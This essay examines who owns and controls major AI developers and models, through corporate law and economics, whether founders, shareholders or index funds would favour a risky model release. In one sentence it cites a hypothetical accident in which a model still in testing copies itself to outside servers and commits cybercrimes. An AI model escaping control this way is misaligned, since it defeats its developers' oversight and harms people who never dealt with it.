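# Public Shareholders and Mission-Driven Founders in AI Companies: Incentives, Control and Risk

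## Who owns AI companies and who controls them

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have owners who want different things. Some are diversified investors, people and funds that hold shares for the return and spread their money over so many companies that the failure of any one hardly matters to them. Others are mission-driven founders, who say they want advanced AI to benefit humanity and claim to accept lower returns to pursue that goal. There are also early backers, who gave or invested money at the start, in some cases for the same reason. These owners can disagree about how long to test a system before release, or whether to sell one that might injure people who never bought it. Who wins such a disagreement depends on legal control, which a large investment does not by itself bring.

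Until 2026 the public could not buy shares in most specialist AI developers. In June SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, went public in an offering that the news agency AP put at a record $86 billion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. It was the first company devoted purely to AI to list, according to *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading* (Bond, 2026), and its share price that day implied a value of about $2 trillion. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private. By early June it had filed confidentially to go public but had not settled on a date, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, has since said that it should be ready in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's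 *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

### What a share gives its holder

A share combines two kinds of rights. Economic rights are a claim on the company's profits and on the proceeds if it is sold. Control rights are the power to elect directors and vote on other matters put to shareholders. In a simple company, each owner holds both in the same proportion. If ten friends put equal sums into a bakery, each gets a tenth of the profit and a tenth of the votes. Company law doesn't require this. The founding document, called the certificate of incorporation or charter, can create shares with only economic rights or only control rights.

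Founders usually hold supervoting shares, which carry more votes than their economic stake would give them. At Meta, publicly traded shares have one vote each, while insiders hold another class with ten. Mark Zuckerberg held 13.6% of the company's equity but had majority control, according to the Delaware judge Laster (2024) in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. Anthropic went further and created five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Each of its seven founders owns about 3.2% of the publicly available class, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, but a single extra share gives the seven together 50.1% of the general vote.

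Shareholders elect a board of directors but do not run the company directly, even with a majority of votes. The board hires and fires the chief executive, approves the budget and decides on large steps such as a sale, and the executives do the rest. Executives, and the board if the question is serious enough, decide whether an AI model is safe enough to release. Shareholders do not normally vote on it. An owner who wants more caution, or less, has to persuade directors or replace them, so it matters who picks the directors. In the two developers with a formal mission, the body that picks them is not the one with the largest financial stake.

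### The owners

A public shareholder is anyone who owns shares bought on a stock exchange. Most of the money invested in such shares comes through institutions such as pension funds, which invest workers' retirement savings, and index funds, which buy every company on a published list in proportion to its size. Institutions held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares in June 2023, and the five largest held 28%, according to Laster. The law requires many institutions to diversify. Anthropic could qualify for one widely followed list, the Nasdaq-100, after fifteen trading days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Funds that track the list would then have to buy the shares, whatever their managers thought of AI. Individuals also buy shares directly, and Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of its offering for them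 (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026).

Venture investors come in earlier, when a company is young and likely to fail, and they bargain for protection. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the usual terms as seats on the board and preferred shares, whose holders get paid before ordinary shareholders. In a typical start-up, venture firms together end up with most of the votes. Fan and Nguyen cite the software company NetScaler, where one venture firm eventually held 60% and the founder 3%. Anthropic's founders kept far more control through five years of much larger fundraising.

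Strategic partners are large companies that invest in an AI developer and also do business with it. Microsoft owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI. Amazon and Google each held Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the offer price of $83, according to The Tech Portal, and a group including Nvidia, Broadcom and Microsoft bought another $26 billion of stock alongside the public offering. Such companies sell chips or rent out computing power, and Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Unlike a pension fund, a strategic partner may care as much about the developer's spending as about its profits, which gives it an extra reason to favour fast growth.

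Employees receive part of their pay in shares or options. Their votes seldom decide anything, but their ability to leave gives them power. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive. A stock market listing lets employees turn their shares into cash. Anthropic's staff, other than the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading.

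Anthropic's seven founders have nearly all their wealth in one company. Bond reported that each sold about $280 million of shares in the offering and kept a stake worth about $23 billion. They have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the motive to get rich, though a founder who plans to spend the money on good causes still has a reason to want more of it.

Not all early backers of AI companies own shares. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has also funded research on the dangers of AI, was one of Anthropic's first investors and holds shares in the company. The news story *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names him among those who stood to gain from the listing. People who donated to OpenAI after it began as a charity in 2015 received no shares, so they have no vote and can expect no dividends.

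### What directors owe in an ordinary company

Anthropic, Meta and many other large American companies are registered in Delaware, whose Court of Chancery hears most of the important disputes about directors. The court requires directors of an ordinary company to try to maximise its long-term value for stockholders. Everyone else's interests count "only instrumentally", according to an earlier ruling quoted in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026). A board may therefore pay for safety testing because an accident would drive away customers or bring lawsuits, but it may not openly give up stockholders' money just to benefit other people.

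This rule constrains directors less in daily business than it might seem to. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess directors who informed themselves and had no personal interest in the outcome, and a board can defend almost any precaution as good for the company in the long run. The rule constrains directors most when they sell control of the company. They must then seek the best price reasonably available, under a doctrine named after the 1986 *Revlon* case. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, discussed the sale of Twitter in an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. He argued that even if the directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police public debate, rejecting his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. This slightly overstates the constraint, since a Delaware board that has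 not put the company up for sale has some room to refuse a bid, but few boards would want to defend that refusal in court.

The duty also does not extend beyond the firm, so it does not cover external harm, which is damage from a company's conduct to people who are neither its owners nor its customers. Laster's example is a factory that can choose between a cheap, dirty process and a cleaner, more expensive one. If it picks the dirty one, the owners keep all the savings while the neighbourhood breathes most of the smoke. Limited liability adds to the imbalance because shareholders can lose only what they invested, whatever harm the company does. Someone who put $1,000 into that factory loses at most $1,000 if it poisons the town's water, and if the damages exceed everything the company owns, the townspeople bear the rest.

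In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Meta shareholder James McRitchie argued that the company's directors should have to consider the harm Meta does to the wider economy, because most of its stockholders are diversified and also own the businesses that suffer. Laster dismissed the case. He held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company, not as owners of everything else in their portfolios, although a charter could provide otherwise. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) notes that a board still has room to curb external harm for the sake of diversified holders, though it does not have to.

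### The public benefit corporation

Since 2013 Delaware has let companies incorporate as public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes Anthropic's public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ..." and adds that this commitment might lead some investors to value the shares lower. OpenAI's business has had the same legal form since October 2025. Weil's *Delaware public benefit corporations no duty to maximize value* counts nearly two dozen Delaware public benefit corporations that trade on stock markets or plan to. The others with a listing, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker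 and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI.

The balancing duty is hard to enforce. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, so a family harmed by an AI system cannot sue the board for neglecting humanity's interests. Only stockholders can bring the claim, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI has discussed with investors, 2% would be about $28 billion of stock. At Anthropic's offer price, about 24,100 shares would have met the $2 million threshold. A stock market listing therefore allows many more shareholders to sue, but a shareholder who sued for more caution would be paying lawyers to defend a purpose that may lower the value of the shares.

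Directors would also have a strong defence against such a plaintiff. They satisfy the duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If they had no conflict of interest, a failure to strike the balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter says so. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for most kinds of fault other than bad faith and disloyalty. The board must report to stockholders at least every two years on its progress towards the public benefit, but it sets the objectives and measures itself, and the statute does not require it to publish the report or have an outsider check it.

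A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, decided on 29 July 2026, thirteen years after the state created the form. MPower Financing, a student lender running short of cash, had accepted a rescue that would raise two existing lenders' ownership from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, saying that the directors in charge had not tested the market properly. The court held that *Revlon*'s duty to seek the best price does not apply to a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance competing interests even when they sell control. It dismissed the claims under the statutory defence, but left open whether judges might scrutinise such a sale more closely in another case. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*,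 conclude that an informed, disinterested board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility".

The plaintiffs in that case complained about money, so the court was not asked whether a board had given too little weight to its public purpose. The defence that protected MPower's directors would probably also protect a board accused of that. The legal form protects directors who want to put safety ahead of profit but puts little pressure on those who do not, so the choice of directors matters a great deal.

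### Who holds control in December 2026

Some developers have added a mission guardian, a person or body with power over the company's board that is responsible for the company's mission rather than investors' returns. A football club could similarly sell most of its shares to a rich investor but let a supporters' trust appoint most of the board. OpenAI's guardian is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a single share with voting rights but no economic rights.

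The table shows who owns and controls the main American developers. According to the conference slides *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%. The slides value the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies a total value of about $500 billion for OpenAI. The percentages therefore probably date from the 2025 reorganisation, and any new shares sold since then will have reduced them.

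| Developer | Legal form | Listed or private | Who holds most votes | Who picks most directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation controlled by a charity | Private | No holder has a majority of the shares | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Listed since November 2026 | The seven founders jointly (50.1% on general matters) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust: three of seven alone, a fourth with the consent of the board's nominating committee |
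| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Ordinary corporation | Listed since June 2026 | Elon Musk | Elon Musk |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Listed | Mark Zuckerberg | Mark Zuckerberg |
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | Ordinary corporation | Listed | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin jointly | Page and Brin |
| Microsoft | Ordinary corporation | Listed | No controlling holder; mostly institutions | Shareholders at large |

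## Theory: what each owner gains and loses from a risky release

Suppose an AI developer has a new model ready, but its engineers want more time to test it. If the company delays, it stays worth 1,000 (all figures in this example are in billions of dollars). If it releases the model now, it has a 97% chance of becoming worth 1,100 and a 3% chance of an accident that leaves it worthless and does 5,000 of uncompensated harm to other people. These numbers are made up, but the size of the company is realistic. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion shortly before it filed to go public, according to Thurrott's *Anthropic Files for an IPO*.

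For shareholders, the average result of releasing is 97% of 1,100, or 1,067, which is 67 more than the 1,000 they would have without the release. The average harm to everyone else is 3% of 5,000, or 150. Subtracting that harm leaves society as a whole with 917, which is 83 less than without the release.

With these payoffs, shareholders come out ahead at any accident risk below about 9.1%, but society does so only below about 1.6%, so their interests conflict anywhere between the two, not just at 3%. If a safety team proved that the risk was 5% rather than 3%, a purely financial owner would still favor the release. The calculation leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. If that gain were more than about 86 for a successful early release, society would come out ahead at a 3% risk too.

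### Gambling with other people's money

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) analyses the same temptation in a business owner who borrows. In its extreme example, an entrepreneur puts $10,000 into a firm and borrows $100 million. He will favour projects with a small chance of an enormous payoff, because he keeps most of the winnings and the lenders bear most of the losses.

An owner can profit even from a project that lowers the firm's total value. In Jensen and Meckling's accounting, the owner's gain equals the lenders' loss minus the fall in the firm's total value. The same accounting applies to the hypothetical release if bystanders replace the lenders. The owners gain 67, which is the bystanders' loss of 150 minus the overall loss of 83.

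Lenders, however, can protect themselves. They expect this temptation, so they charge more interest and write limits on the owner's conduct into the loan. Because the owner pays that extra interest, he has a reason to accept limits on what he can do. As Jensen and Meckling noted, lenders get paid for the risk that limited liability shifts onto them. Bystanders have no contract with an AI company, so it doesn't pay them for the risk they bear.

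Research on corporate governance has mostly been about a different problem, managers who fail their shareholders. Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, list self-dealing, low effort and excessive growth among the usual complaints. A common remedy is to pay managers in shares or options so that they want what shareholders want. In the hypothetical company, that remedy makes things worse for everyone else. A manager on a fixed salary gains little from a successful release and loses his job after an accident, so he would rather wait. Options give him a reason to go ahead.

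Would it help if the victims could sue? Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that cannot pay in full for the harm they do. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment exactly as he would treat one for $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has. In the model, society wants the level of care *x* that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*

where *x* is the cost of the care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident that remains, and *L* is the harm. Suppose the law makes an injurer pay however careful he was, and he cares only about his average result. If his assets *y* are smaller than *L*, he minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *y* instead. He takes too little care, and he also takes up activities that he would avoid if he had to pay for all the damage.

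Suppose extra testing would cut the accident risk from 3% to 1%. The reduction is worth 22 to the owners, who have 1,100 to lose, and 122 to society, which has 6,100 to lose. If the tests cost 50, the owners will skip them.

A right to sue has no effect in this case, because the accident leaves the company with no assets to pay damages. Liability could deter the owners if the developer belonged to a larger company whose other businesses a court could seize. Those businesses would have to be worth more than about 2,230 for the expected loss to exceed the 67 that the owners expect to gain.

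### What a profit cap does

In Jensen and Meckling's analysis, lenders prefer a safe project because they get none of the extra profit if a risky one succeeds. A cap on profits puts shareholders in much the same position. Suppose investors in the invented company can receive at most 1,000 in total. They get the full 1,000 if the company delays, but a release gives them a 97% chance of 1,000 and a 3% chance of nothing, for an average of 970. Self-interest alone now leads them to prefer delay.

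The cap turns investors against release only if it is close to the company's current value. If the cap is above about 1,031, they prefer release again. Investors in a young company worth far less than its cap think like ordinary shareholders, because they hardly expect to reach the cap.

Someone also has to own the profits above the cap. In the example, this owner gets nothing from delay and an average of 97 from release, which is a stronger motive to release than the shareholders had before the cap. If the owner is a charity that counts the expected harm of 150, it will still refuse to release. OpenAI formerly had a profit cap, with a charity entitled to the excess, and the theory suggests that the charity's judgement mattered more for safety than the cap did.

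### What else the owner has

An owner's fear of an accident depends on how much of their wealth it would destroy. Portfolio theory separates risk specific to one firm from risk that affects the whole market. Investors can remove the first kind by spreading their money across many firms. Jensen and Meckling cite a finding that dividing it equally among 40 randomly chosen stocks eliminates about 55% of the total risk.

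Economists often describe dislike of risk with logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. Suppose a pension fund with this utility has $100 billion, including $1 billion in the AI developer. A successful release raises the fund's total to $100.1 billion, and an accident lowers it to $99 billion. The fund gains $67 million on average, and it would pay less than $200,000 to receive that average gain for certain. It therefore favors the release, unless the accident would also damage its other holdings.

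Now take a selfish founder with the same attitude to risk and 2% of the company. His stake is worth 20 if the company waits, 22 if the release succeeds and nothing after an accident. If his other wealth is only 0.1, delay gives him a utility of ln(20.1), or 3.00. Release gives him 0.97 × ln(22.1) + 0.03 × ln(0.1), or 2.93, so he delays. The table compares him with a founder who has the same stake but 5 outside the company. The fifth column shows the guaranteed wealth that each founder would find as attractive as the release.

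| Wealth outside the company | Total if he delays | Total if the release succeeds | Total after an accident | Guaranteed wealth as good as releasing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.1 | 22.1 | 0.1 | 18.8 | Delay |
| 5 | 25 | 27 | 5 | 25.7 | Release |

The founder starts to prefer release at about 1.1 of outside wealth. The second founder prefers it because he no longer fears ruin; he is no greedier than the first and believes the same things about the model. Cashing out can therefore make a founder less careful, even though people often see it as harmless prudence. The table holds the stake fixed to isolate the effect of outside wealth, but the first founder also prefers release if he actually sells a quarter of his shares.

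By this measure, Anthropic's founders are still on the cautious side. On Bond's figures, each sold only about 1% of their shares in the offering, and a selfish person in that position would delay the release. However, their pledge to give away most of their wealth may make them less cautious. A twentieth billion adds very little to a founder's own life, but a charity can do nearly as much good with it as with the nineteenth. Founders who think of their fortunes as money to give away should therefore care mostly about the average size of those fortunes, as the pension fund does, and release raises that average.

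Logarithmic utility may also overstate how much a founder fears an accident, because someone left with $100 million is still very rich. But he would lose his life's work and his good name, which outside wealth doesn't replace.

### A founder who counts the harm

So far nobody in the example has cared about the 5,000, but a founder needs to care only a little to change his choice. If we ignore his dislike of risk, he expects to gain 1.34 from releasing, which is 2% of the 67. If he values each dollar of other people's money at two cents, he adds 1.31 for the other shareholders and subtracts 3 for the bystanders. The total is negative, so he delays. Someone who sincerely wants AI to benefit humanity should find this decision easy, provided he accepts the 3% figure and waiting does prevent the accident.

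Suppose the founder doubts the second condition and believes that if he waits, a rival will release a similar model with a 5% chance of the same accident. Expected harm is then 250 if he delays and 150 if he releases first. He concludes that he should release, and he is more certain of this the more he cares about humanity.

The "better us than a rival" argument is valid only if going first stops the rival. If the rival releases anyway, the founder has added 150 of expected harm to the rival's 250. With these numbers, his release has to lower the chance of the rival's release by more than 60 percentage points to reduce total expected harm. Such a large reduction is hard to achieve, since a successful product tends to attract competitors. A looser version of the argument is that a careful company at the front of the field can influence rivals and lawmakers. This may be true, but the influence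 would have to prevent more than 150 of expected harm elsewhere.

Rivalry also makes shareholders more willing to take risks. If waiting would let a competitor take the company's customers and leave it worth 800, shareholders gain from release as long as the accident risk is below about 27%. A founder who believes a rival is dangerous and an investor who cares only about money will then both vote for release, so nobody with power in the company has a reason to object.

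### Why a share price cannot reflect extinction

Some AI researchers fear an accident in which everyone dies. The price investors will pay for a share depends on what it returns in each possible future and how much they would value money in that future. After human extinction, no one would be left to collect dividends. Insurance against extinction would also be worthless, because no one would be left to pay or receive a claim.

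If the accident in the example caused human extinction instead of only bankrupting the company, investors would still get 1,100 with 97% probability and nothing otherwise, so the shares would still be worth 1,067.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) formalizes this argument. Investors in the model buy AI shares partly as protection against losing their income to AI, which pushes up the price. The chance ξ that an AI breakthrough causes extinction enters the price formula only through the factor (1 − ξ). This factor reduces the weight on futures in which people survive the breakthrough, and no term measures how bad extinction would be. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write everything except the preface, where he warns that a later proposition is wrong as stated. The step used here does not rely on that proposition and can be checked by hand.

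Extinction risk can still affect market prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that people who expect extinction have less reason to save. Interest rates after inflation would then rise, and fear of extinction would lower share prices. But this would affect every company. A supermarket chain worth 1,000 would fall to about 970, because its shares also pay nothing in 3% of futures. The AI company would therefore gain the full 10% relative to the supermarket, the same as if the release carried no risk. If the risk were bankruptcy instead, the supermarket would keep its value and the AI company would gain only 6.7% relative to it. An investor choosing between shares therefore has less reason to avoid a company that might cause extinction than one that might go bankrupt.

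Interest rates are also an ambiguous signal, because they would rise if people expected AI to make everyone much richer. In a plainer version of their argument, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year rates were low, and wrote that either investors thought such powerful AI was decades away or the market was badly wrong.

Investors may fear extinction as much as anyone else, but selling does not make a small shareholder any safer, so that fear gives him no reason to accept a lower price. The share price therefore leaves out the value of avoiding extinction. By contrast, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who decides for everyone and would give up a substantial share of all consumption to avoid a risk of extinction that looks almost negligible, especially if the planner is patient and AI promises fast growth.

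### When profit-seekers are careful

The example may overstate shareholders' willingness to take the risk, since a real company can suffer for recklessness long before a catastrophe. If a reputation for care raised the value of a company that delays to 1,070, its owners would wait. Jensen and Meckling similarly argued that an owner who cheats lenders will pay more for his next loan, so honesty can be profitable. They added that this restraint weakens as the owner nears the end of his career.

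A developer's concern for its reputation protects its customers more than other people. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, contrasts two accidents. In one, an AI coding tool introduces a bug that shuts down a client's systems. Clients can see that and take their business elsewhere. In the other, a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes against people who never dealt with the developer. Market pressure does much less to prevent the second kind of accident, which is the kind in the example. A disaster would also hurt the reputation of the whole AI industry, but the company that caused it would bear only part of that damage.

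Compulsory insurance could make owners count the harm to victims when they decide whether to release. An insurer who judged the risk correctly would charge at least 150 to cover the victims, and owners who had to pay that before the release would expect to end up with 917, so they would delay. They would not buy this cover voluntarily, as Shavell showed, because most of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that compulsory cover improves care when insurers can observe it but weakens the incentive to take care when they can't. Insurers may be unable to judge how safe an untested AI model is, and none has $5 trillion to pay out. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes a specialised insurer for the few largest developers, preferably one that they own jointly.

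Regulators can act before an accident. A fine of 70 for releasing without approval would cut the owners' expected result to 997 and reverse their choice, because the company pays it whether or not an accident follows. A much larger fine after the accident would not deter them, because the company would have no money left to pay it. Prison can still deter people who have no more money to lose, as Shavell noted. It may also matter which people in the company a regulator punishes. Pommey (2026) shows that the split of penalties between them matters once some of them cannot pay, although it is irrelevant in the standard theory.

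In theory, a company can also spend too much on safety. It would lose that money anyway if it went bankrupt, so a firm close to ruin gets its precautions at a discount. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, argue that overspending can never happen when precautions only limit the damage from an accident and don't make it less likely. At a 3% risk of ruin, the discount is three cents in the dollar, which is too small to change the result in the example.

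### When mission-driven founders are not

The example may also be too favorable to founders, because it assumes they know the true probabilities. A founder's concern for the public protects it only if his estimate of the risk is roughly right. Suppose he counts every dollar of harm in full but thinks the accident risk is 1%. He expects the company to be worth 1,089 and the harm to be 50, which leaves 1,039, so he releases, believing this is the right choice. The true risk is 3%, and he has made the same choice as the selfish shareholder.

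Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry full of venture-backed start-ups, and also describes a selection problem called the winner's curse. Suppose five well-meaning developers estimate the risk independently, and each has a one-in-five chance of putting it below the 1.6% at which release looks good for society. The chance that at least one of them does so is about two in three. Any one of them can release, so the public is exposed to the judgement of whichever developer most underestimates the risk. A company whose shareholders want to go faster is therefore not obviously more dangerous than one whose founder has convinced himself that release is worth the risk.

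A founder may also value being first for its own sake. The selfish founder with $0.1 billion outside the company turned down the risky release because it was worth about $1.3 billion less to him than waiting. He would release if being first were worth more than that to him. Public shareholders get no such satisfaction from owning an index fund, so they are more cautious in this respect.

Founders are especially likely to misjudge a rival's risk, because they know their own precautions in detail and see little of anyone else's. Suppose two founders both care about the public and each runs a company with a 3% risk, but each thinks the other's risk is 5%. Both reason "better us than a rival" and release, hoping to preempt the other. The expected harm is 300, all of which they could have avoided by agreeing to wait, if each could trust the other to keep the agreement.

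## Theory: does owning the whole market make investors careful?

Two founders who each fear the other's recklessness may both release AI systems too early, even though both would rather wait. An investor who owned shares in both companies would have reason to favor caution even if the founders did not trust each other. It would gain little when one company took customers from the other, and if an accident damaged the wider economy, it would lose money on its other shares as well. Broad index funds best fit what lawyers and economists call a universal owner, an investor who holds a slice of the whole market and so bears some of the harm that one company does to the others.

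A diversified investor has little reason to fear one company's bankruptcy, but might still be the safest owner an AI developer could have if the case for universal ownership is right.

### Owning the victims too

*Systematic Stewardship* (Gordon, 2022) uses portfolio theory to argue that an index fund gains little from improving any single company, because diversification already removes firm-specific risk. The fund can gain a lot from preventing a disaster that hits everything it owns. In the paper's example, an activist investor may urge a large bank to take more risk because that would make the bank's own shares worth more on average. An index fund should consider voting against the activist, because a failure like that of Lehman Brothers in 2008 can cause losses across its whole portfolio.

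Gordon also discusses an example by the legal scholar Madison Condon in which ExxonMobil, whose products account for about 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, cuts its production massively. Exxon's value falls sharply, but a diversified investor comes out ahead because climate change does less damage to the rest of the portfolio. However, Gordon notes that other producers may pump the oil that Exxon leaves in the ground. As with the bank, one AI developer's mistake could be enough to cause a disaster, but the developer is in Exxon's position if a rival would release a similar model anyway.

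In the hypothetical release, the company gains $67 billion on average and other people suffer $150 billion of expected harm. An investor who owns the same small fraction of every company receives that fraction of the gain and bears the same fraction of any harm to the other companies. The investor therefore prefers to delay the release if the other companies bear more than about 45% of the total harm (67/150).

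Risk aversion changes this less than one might expect. Suppose the whole market is worth 100,000 and the developer makes up 1% of it. An index investor with logarithmic utility would want delay once the chance of an accident reached about 44%, compared with 45% for a risk-neutral investor, who considers only the average outcome. The relative difference grows with the size of the disaster. If an accident would ruin the developer and halve the value of everything else, the risk-neutral investor would accept a 0.20% chance of it and the risk-averse investor 0.14%.

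Universal ownership could also affect the risk of extinction, because a vote might stop the release, while a sale of shares would not. A universal owner with a decisive vote could block the release, giving up a gain of 100 to protect a market worth 100,000. Even if it cared only about the expected value of its holdings, it should oppose any release with more than about a 0.1% chance of extinction.

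Some large investors accept the general argument. In 2017, the head of Japan's government pension fund said the fund's returns depended mainly on the market as a whole (Tallarita, 2023, *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*). Karamally (2026), in a primer for the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, describes managing climate risk as part of a long-term diversified investor's fiduciary duty.

### Rivals with the same shareholders

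A universal owner also has less to gain from one company beating another. Gordon gives the example of fast food. If Burger King improves its operations, it will probably take most of its new customers from McDonald's, and an index fund owns both.

Suppose half of the 100 that a successful release adds to the developer's value is taken from rivals the fund also owns. The fund then loses 50 on those rivals with 97% probability, or 48.5 on average. Its average gain from the release falls from 67 to 18.5, and it prefers to delay the release if more than about 12% of the harm falls on its holdings. If rivals lost more than about 69 of the 100, the fund would prefer delay even if the accident hurt nobody outside the company. Rivals would partly offset these losses by picking up customers if the developer went bankrupt. If that business were worth 500 to them, the 12% threshold would rise to about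 22%.

The same logic applies to a race. Suppose A and B are each worth 1,000, and a release only moves customers between them. A company that releases alone takes customers worth 100 from the other, and if both release, neither gains customers. Each release carries the usual 3% risk of ruin. The table leaves out harm to bystanders and any customers a company would gain if its rival were ruined.

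| Decision | Average value of A | Average value of B | Average value to an owner of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Only A releases | 1,067 | 903 | 1,970 |
| Both release | 970 | 970 | 1,940 |

Investors who own only A want it to release whatever B does. If B waits, releasing gives them 1,067 instead of 1,000, and if B releases, it gives them 970 instead of 903. B's owners reason the same way, so both companies release and each group gets 970, when it would have had 1,000 if both had waited. An investor who owned both companies equally would want both to wait, even with no concern for the public.

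The ownership of American AI developers overlaps considerably like this. A fund that holds Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet indirectly owns a small part of OpenAI through Microsoft and of Anthropic through Amazon and Alphabet. But it has no stake in a Chinese developer outside its index, so the fund would lose money if its companies lost customers to that developer.

Economists disagree about whether shared owners soften competition in practice. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu tracked US airlines' ticket prices on individual routes as the overlap between the airlines' shareholders changed, partly because BlackRock had bought another large fund manager. They estimated that common ownership raised fares by 3% to 7%. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the evidence in a 2022 paper and rejected this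 conclusion. They attributed the correlation with fares to the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership, rather than to who owned the airlines. They also found that the results depended on how much control shareholders are assumed to keep while an airline is bankrupt.

If the critics are right, there is little reason to expect index funds to slow an AI race without deliberately trying. If Azar and colleagues are right, the pressure that slows the race could also raise prices. Gordon replies that, unlike a cartel, preventing an economy-wide disaster helps consumers and workers as well as shareholders. That is fair for banks and climate, but delaying two competing AI products would make the public safer and also leave customers with less choice. Gordon expects each fund manager to decide separately, which reduces the legal danger but makes it harder to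 get both companies to wait.

### Harm that misses the portfolio

The 45% threshold is hard to meet, because a fund bears only the harm that lowers the value of companies it owns. In a study of climate change, Tallarita notes that index funds do not count harm to consumers or very small firms. Their holdings are also weighted towards rich countries. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people and 15% of its output, but produce only 8% of the revenues of companies held by BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds.

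The type of accident therefore matters as much as its size. If an AI system disabled payment networks for a month, much of the damage would fall on listed companies. If it helped someone release a disease in a poor country, the deaths might barely affect the portfolio's value. Some harm could even raise that value. When an AI system replaces a worker, she loses her wages, while her former employer's shareholders may gain from the saving. Gordon accepts that the people who ultimately own a fund have interests beyond their portfolios, and that much of the economy lies outside stock market portfolios.

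Tallarita adds that funds probably discount the distant future too heavily. Experts on climate damage mostly recommend a discount rate of 1% to 3% a year, while the stock market's rate is 7% or more. Damage of 5,000 thirty years from now counts as about 2,760 today at 2%, but only about 660 at 7%. He concedes there is little evidence on the rate investors actually apply to climate measures. For an AI accident in the next few years, the choice of rate would make little difference.

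Diversification makes investors bolder when most of the harm falls outside their portfolios. Gordon writes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that diversified investors already encourage companies to take risks and pay out cash, even though this makes each company more likely to become insolvent. The same fund might therefore want an AI developer to risk bankruptcy but not a financial crisis. Its votes help the public only if it can tell which kind of risk it is being asked to approve.

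### Little reason to act and few votes to act with

Even a fund with a strong financial interest in safety needs to pay people to press companies for it. Suppose all $150 billion of the expected harm would fall on listed companies, so that delay is worth $83 billion to their shareholders. If a manager's funds held 8% of every company, delay would save its clients about $6.6 billion on average. At a fee of 0.05% a year, the manager's annual revenue would rise by about $3.3 million. That would pay for a small team of analysts, but not for a major campaign against one of the world's most powerful companies. Competing managers would also benefit without sharing the cost.

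Gordon knows this and does not ask index funds to lead. He suggests that they support better disclosure, wait for more specialised investors to propose changes, and then vote on those proposals. *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship* (Rose, 2024) questions whether diversified investors would gain even from this limited role, given the practical obstacles and the other tools available to them.

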